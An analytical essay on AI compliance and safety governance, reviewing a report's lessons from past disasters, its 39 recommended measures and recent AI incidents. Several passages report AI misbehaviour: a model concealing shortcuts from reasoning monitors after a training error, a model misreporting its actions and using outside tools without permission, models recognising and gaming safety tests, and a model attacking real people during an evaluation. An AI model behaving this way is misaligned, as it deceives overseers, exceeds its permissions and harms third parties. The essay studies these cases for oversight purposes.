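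The Future of Life Institute grades more widely, with seven reviewers assessing nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.0 would be an A. The table compares some of the results with those in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had the three lowest scores in 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
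|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |

The reviewers choose their own weights, so small changes in the scores mean little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, that several reviewers share its concerns, and that only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores are "not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use.

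More importantly, the index mostly measures companies against the reviewers' view of good practice, while a compliance failure is a failure to follow a rule that already applies. A company could follow every rule that applies to it and still get an F. The finding on weakened pledges, which the reviewers call moving the goalposts, comes closest to measuring compliance, but it is unclear under Tkeshelashvili and Saade's definition whether rewriting a policy before breaking it counts as a failure.

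California's SB 53 was meant to make it harder for AI companies to ignore their published safety policies. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that, at that level, OpenAI's safety policy required extra protections against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous and that it had intended the protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves, since a company that writes an unclear clause is also the first to interpret it.

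Serious incidents can also go undisclosed for months. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). The case strongly supports the lesson about independent verification. Companies have begun to act on that lesson. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers independent external testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. But testing a finished model would not necessarily have revealed the May incident.

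### What makes AI harder to regulate

Tkeshelashvili and Saade identify three difficulties particular to AI, each a reason to doubt that safeguards from older industries would work. First, there is no agreed definition of safety, so companies may release models in a legal grey area. Second, the models are opaque, so regulators struggle to write lasting rules and may write rules driven by fear instead. Third, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make liability harder to assign, because the link between what a deployer intended and what happened weakens as agents act on one another's results.

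The missing definition matters most here. *When Code Isn't Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024), which Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite, argues that nobody can specify or audit modern AI systems against regulations as engineers can with earlier technologies, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than deliberate design. Under US aviation guidance, by contrast, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check a design against that figure because they know how often parts fail. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. A system that relies on a single such sensor, as Boeing's MCAS did, would miss the target by a factor of 10,000 if every sensor failure caused a crash.

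An AI model has no such parts with known failure rates, so developers depend on testing the whole model. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. (A system that fails with probability *p* passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) Showing that an agent does serious harm less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Even that would not be enough if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

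AI companies accept much of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI treats that as an aspiration, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

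I think the organisational lessons carry over even without a measurable safety limit. Boeing's test pilot called the ten-second reaction "catastrophic", and Boeing didn't need a calculation to tell the regulator. Similarly, an AI company can protect staff who raise concerns, or let somebody outside the sales team delay a release, without knowing a model's failure rate. But the lack of a limit still matters, because an engineer who can show that a design misses a fixed target has a strong case against a manager with a deadline. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at NASA's booster contractor feared the cold but lacked the data to make such a case, and they were overruled. AI safety staff will often be in the same position, so AI companies may need those protections more than Boeing did, and find them harder to use.

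The lack of an agreed standard limits independent verification more directly. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but cannot certify that the model is safe. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that the companies' own safety policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

Opacity is less of an obstacle when harm happens often enough to measure. The applicants suing Workday can compare rejection rates by age without understanding how the software ranks people. That method doesn't work for a disaster that has not happened yet. The worry about liability also looks narrower so far than it did in 2024. Judge Lin readily treated software as something employers delegate decisions to, and in the Gemini incident Google was running the test itself. The hard cases will be those in which a customer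 combines several companies' agents and each supplier can plausibly blame another.

The lesson about adaptive regulation had an unusual test in June 2026. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with each customer approved individually, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A request about one model can hardly be out of date, but other companies can't prepare for it as they could for a published rule.

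### Google's accidental penalty

Developers read the reasoning a model writes before its answer to catch misbehaviour. They penalise unwanted behaviour in training, but Google's practice is not to penalise what the model writes in its reasoning, because the model could learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning in one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The error had made the written reasoning a less reliable way to detect shortcuts, much as the control-room light at Three Mile Island misled the operators about the valve.

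If the practice counts as an organisational policy, this was a compliance failure. "By accident" suggests a performance failure, in which a person or a piece of software did not do what the established process required. It would be a procedural failure if Google had the policy but nothing in its training system to enforce it. One test is whether careful staff following the existing procedure could have made the same mistake. If they could, correcting the person or the faulty setting would not prevent it from happening again in the next run, and the remedy is an automatic check that blocks any penalty based on the reasoning. Google's account does not settle which kind of failure it was, but it is more useful to act as if it was procedural, since the check would also catch a careless employee's mistake.

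### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult work alone, so OpenAI gave up a product with obvious commercial value.

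The model's behaviour would count as a performance failure, but the company's procedure caught the problem before the public could use the model. A collection of disasters leaves out cases like this. The case is also evidence against the view of Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, that AI companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

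It is still only one decision, and conditions favoured it. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, so a bad release would have drawn unusual attention. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and the delay was short, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so safety and sales were partly aligned, whereas they conflicted at Boeing under its Southwest contract.

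It is also unclear how firm the rule was. Jain said the model missed a standard, and OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. But in July the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. As long as they keep that power, they could release a model that fails the next evaluation.

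## The 39 recommended measures and the business case for them

In Part 2, Tkeshelashvili and Saade recommend 39 measures, of which they label 22 technical and 17 policy-oriented. They arrange the measures by where each applies in the seven-stage AI lifecycle that Louie Kangeter set out in a 2024 IST report. One measure is to make models meet an internal safety standard before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model missed such a standard.

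| Stage | For | Technical | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Builders | 3 | 1 | Publish a "data card" on where the training data came from |
| Model architecture | Builders | 4 | 2 | Form a compliance team from several departments |
| Training and evaluation | Builders | 6 | 3 | Set safety benchmarks that a model must pass |
| Deployment | Builders and users | 2 | 3 | Track and report incidents |
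| Application | Builders and users | 2 | 1 | Keep a person in control of high-risk actions |
| User interaction | Builders and users | 2 | 3 | Let people opt out of automated decisions |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Builders and users | 3 | 4 | Bring in independent reviewers |

The first 19 measures are officially for builders alone, but two items listed under model architecture, the compliance team and the security programme, carry a note extending them to every later stage, so a bank that only buys AI needs them too. The technical label is loose, since it covers human oversight and emergency shutdown, which are largely about who may decide what. The 39 measures contain fewer than 39 separate ideas, because privacy-preserving technology, bias checks and watermarking (marks that identify AI-made content) each appear twice, at different stages.

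### What companies would have to do

The compliance team includes people from legal, product, engineering, data, cybersecurity, ethics and internal audit. It keeps policies consistent between stages, sets the safety benchmarks, and later audits released models against the law and the company's own rules. Tkeshelashvili and Saade do not say whether the team can stop a release, the power it would most need when a deadline is close.

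The benchmarks are for exceptionally capable models. Tkeshelashvili and Saade compare them to crash tests for cars and want them to cover accuracy, fairness, bias and robustness. A footnote suggests running them after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and adjusting the training where the model does badly. That would catch problems early, but a model repeatedly corrected against the same test may learn to pass it without learning to behave safely. Another measure partly addresses this by having developers test the model on examples unlike its training data.

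Incident reporting means having staff document breaches and escalate violations such as jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. In third-party reviews, outsiders periodically check safety, security and performance, and may also assess risks before release. The usefulness of these reviews depends heavily on who chooses and pays the reviewers, how much access they get and whether the company must act on their findings, but the measure doesn't specify any of these.

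For human oversight, a company decides in advance which actions an AI agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. The person also needs enough time to step in, as Boeing's simulator test showed. A shutdown protocol sets out when and how staff must switch a system off and how they verify that it is off. The protocol is of little use for a model that outsiders have already downloaded.

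Tkeshelashvili and Saade do not expect any company to adopt all 39 measures. They want companies to choose measures in proportion to a product's intended use, its potential risks and its field, which can range from entertainment to health care, finance and national security. A small games studio would therefore have less paperwork than a hospital. But they give no thresholds, so a company that wants to do little can decide that its product is low-risk.

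Tkeshelashvili and Saade draw nine priorities from the full list: proportionality, acknowledging the risks that remain, data management and privacy, cybersecurity, safety and risk assessment, staff training, transparency, explainability, and non-discrimination. These cover most of the 39 measures, so they are not much help to a company that can afford only five measures. They also leave out independent review, even though it was one of the four lessons of Part 1.

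The second priority is based on the idea that an unforeseen harm is not always a compliance failure. Tkeshelashvili and Saade would treat such a harm as a lesson for builders, users and regulators, because AI has too short a track record for anyone to know which controls work. Companies may then call any embarrassing failure unforeseeable. A good incident log is the best protection against that, because earlier reports of the same fault would show that the company had been warned.

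### Choosing measures for a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The retailer is a user because it did not develop the model, and hiring is one of the high-impact uses that Tkeshelashvili and Saade single out. The retailer might choose the measures below. The last column applies their definitions of the three kinds of failure.

| Measure | What the retailer does | Failure it addresses |
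|---|---|---|
| Compliance team | Makes named people from HR, legal and IT responsible for the tool, with power to suspend it | Institutional |
| Staff training | Teaches recruiters what the scores mean and when to disregard them | Procedural |
| User consent | Tells applicants about the tool beforehand, explains how it decides and offers an appeal | Procedural |
| Human oversight | Has a recruiter check a sample of rejections every week | Performance |
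| Third-party review | Pays an outside auditor to compare results for different groups | Performance |
| Monitoring for drift | Watches for changes in who gets through as the applicants or the software change | Performance |
| Shutdown protocol | Sets the results at which recruiters must go back to reading applications themselves | Procedural |

Together, these would probably have caught iTutor's age limits. A recruiter who looked at a few dozen rejections would have noticed that women over 55 were always rejected. Subtler bias is harder to find, and the list offers the retailer little help with it. Both measures that name bias testing are for builders only. The priority on non-discrimination mentions bias work during monitoring, but none of the seven monitoring measures does. The retailer would have to get the vendor's test results, ideally as a condition of the contract, or have its own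 auditor look for bias.

It would also have to decide what counts as fair. Tkeshelashvili and Saade recommend checking data against metrics "such as demographic parity and equalized odds", which can conflict. Demographic parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to be equally accurate for each group: it must accept the same share of suitable people (call this *t*) and wrongly accept the same share of unsuitable people (*f*). If a share *b* of a group is suitable, the tool selects *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*) of that group. When *t* and *f* are the same for groups A and B, the difference between their selection rates is:

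(*t* − *f*) × (*b*_A − *b*_B)

If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are suitable, a tool that selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in each group will select 50% of group A and 38% of group B. It satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity because of the 12-percentage-point difference. That difference disappears only if the groups are equally suitable or if the tool selects suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, and so doesn't distinguish between them. The retailer therefore has to choose a metric before it can tell an auditor what to look for.

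### Little for leaders, nothing for regulators

Five of the nine priorities specify the kind of failure they address, which is procedural, performance or both. None mentions institutional failure, although it is one of the three categories in the key to the full list, and leadership failed at Boeing, Theranos, FTX and OceanGate. The definition of institutional failure mentions board committees, but the list has no measures on board oversight, executive pay or whistleblower protection. The compliance team comes closest to addressing institutional failure, but FTX's founder could have appointed one and ignored it.

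The measures don't include a protected route for employees to take safety findings to the board or the regulator. For Boeing's ten-second test result, such a route would have been more useful than either of the two measures that might have applied. Under the incident-reporting measure, the test pilot could have reported the result to a compliance team inside Boeing. Another measure asks companies to share safety information "responsibly" with governments, among others, which might have got the result to the FAA. But Boeing's managers would have decided what was responsible, and they had a strong financial reason to keep the result quiet.

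Part 2 contains no measures for regulators as rule-makers. Tkeshelashvili and Saade address it to builders and users of AI, and include governments only as users. That is a reasonable limit for a practical guide, but it leaves the last of Part 1's four lessons, on adaptive regulation, without any recommendation.

Other guides neglect leadership too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and guidance from NIST. The most common types were testing and auditing (127) and risk management (125). The researchers called for more work on the organisational conditions that reduce risk, such as whether staff feel safe to speak up and whether anyone eases competitive pressure. They acknowledged that a catalogue of measures naturally favours actions that people can observe.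 An outsider can check whether a company has published a model card much more easily than whether its staff feel safe to speak up.

### Expert agreement in place of trials

Tkeshelashvili and Saade based the measures on their historical cases, interviews, existing frameworks and the views of IST's working group, which agreed on the final list. The frameworks include NIST's, the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Some footnotes cite technical research, such as a study of how to reduce bias in clinical models. Such research can show that a technique changes a model but not that companies using it have fewer failures, and none of the 39 measures comes with evidence of fewer failures.

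Agreement among experts is still some evidence for a measure, especially when separate groups reach the same view. In a 2024 survey included in the MIT collection, Uuk and colleagues asked experts which measures would best reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Three stood out: reporting incidents and disclosing security information, independent pre-release audits, and pre-release risk assessments. All three are in Part 2. But the experts read the same frameworks and often work in the same circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings.

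The frameworks have weaknesses. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a UK data protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for advice that could compromise security if a company followed it as written, and four industry experts checked the results. The researchers found 136 concerns and judged that the NIST framework did not address 69% of the risks they had identified. They agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their severity scores were still judgements, and they acknowledge that companies often use these documents for security, which was not the documents' main purpose.

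Vague instructions were a major cause of the problems. The researchers called one type an "under-defined process", which lacks details a company needs to follow it securely. Several of the 39 measures would probably get the same criticism. The shutdown measure, for example, recommends that companies specify the circumstances for a shutdown but suggests none.

Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) address this problem in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*. Their think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already condensed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. The guide adds steps for carrying these out, the teams likely to be involved, and references chosen from more than 1,200 sources. A company that has picked its measures from Part 2 could use it to work out how to implement them. Crichton and colleagues admit that their advice is still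 one-size-fits-all and needs adapting to each use. Like Part 2, the guide collects recommended practices and does not test whether they prevent harm.

### Tests that models recognise

The comparison with crash tests is flawed because AI models, unlike cars, increasingly show awareness that they may be being tested. This flaw was less obvious in March 2025. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that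 Chinese models had almost no such awareness until recently but came close to American ones within months.

Under the 3/*n* limit, 10,000 clean tests imply a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of the tests and the tester discards those, 5,700 remain and the limit rises to about 5 in 10,000. That increase alone would be tolerable, but the discarded tests may be the most important ones, because a scenario that gives a model a dramatic chance to misbehave is also likely to look staged.

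*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. The paper investigates an incident from July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulations that recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A clean result deserves less trust if the model suspected a test, since it may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching.

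Regulators met this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only until it ended. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to rely less on benchmarks and more on measures that apply after release, such as logging, monitoring and incident reports. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. And some independent reviewers told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

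### Does compliance pay?

Tkeshelashvili and Saade also argue that compliance has six business benefits: lower regulatory risk, competitive advantage, access to government contracts, easier recruitment, more valuable customer relationships and greater appeal to investors.

The first has the most evidence, though less than it had in 2025. Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite four GDPR fines totaling about a quarter of a billion euros in December 2024, along with Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the OpenAI fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court based its decision on jurisdiction. Ireland's data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator in the EU in February 2024, after the company set up an Irish subsidiary. The Italian authority did not issue its fine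 until November, and the court held that the case belonged in Dublin by then, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI therefore escaped the fine because of where it had its European base, which has nothing to do with any of the 39 measures.

It had been the only final GDPR decision on the period when generative AI reached the public, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. At that rate, the expected cost of a possible €15 million fine is €195,000, which could be less than the cost of a serious compliance programme. A prominent AI company probably faces a higher risk than the average firm, and regulators still issue smaller fines. In July 2026 the Italian authority fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly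 for preparing its data protection assessment late, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

Avoiding interruptions to business may be a better reason to comply. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks. Meta paused training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year after pressure from the Irish regulator. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts both as cases where regulators changed a company's conduct without a fine. For a company racing its rivals, a year's delay could easily cost more than €15 million.

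The evidence for competitive advantage is a claim by the consultancy Bain that companies with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. This is a correlation, which could arise because well-managed companies are better at both making money from AI and controlling its risks. Bain also sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in the result. A more convincing study would follow similar companies before and after some of them adopted a responsible AI programme.

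The case for government contracts has a good precedent in a federal cybersecurity order that led suppliers to turn on certain logging features by default. Tkeshelashvili and Saade report that this became standard across cloud services. The US government spent more than $100 billion on information technology in 2023, so its preferences matter to suppliers, but those preferences can change quickly. In April 2025, a month after Part 2 came out, the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era guidance on buying AI cited in the argument.

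The remaining three benefits are less well supported. The claim about recruitment is based on the working group's own experience, and the claim about customers has no source. For investors, Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite two articles by law firms, which advise clients on these risks. All three claims are plausible, but none includes a figure.

Boeing shows why even a sound business case may not persuade managers. Avoiding simulator training protected nearly $400 million, while the two crashes cost the company around $20 billion. On those figures, the risk made financial sense to anyone who put the chance of disaster below 2%, and Boeing's managers probably thought it was far lower. A company also bears only part of the harm it causes. The business case is therefore weakest for rare disasters, which are the main subject of Part 1.

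Research from outside AI gives some idea of what reduces violations. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, found that large US companies with ethics programmes did not commit fewer workplace safety violations. Outside inspection has a better record. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% at these workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Safety inspectors can check a workplace against detailed rules, which AI reviewers mostly lack, but the result favours independent review over internal programmes.
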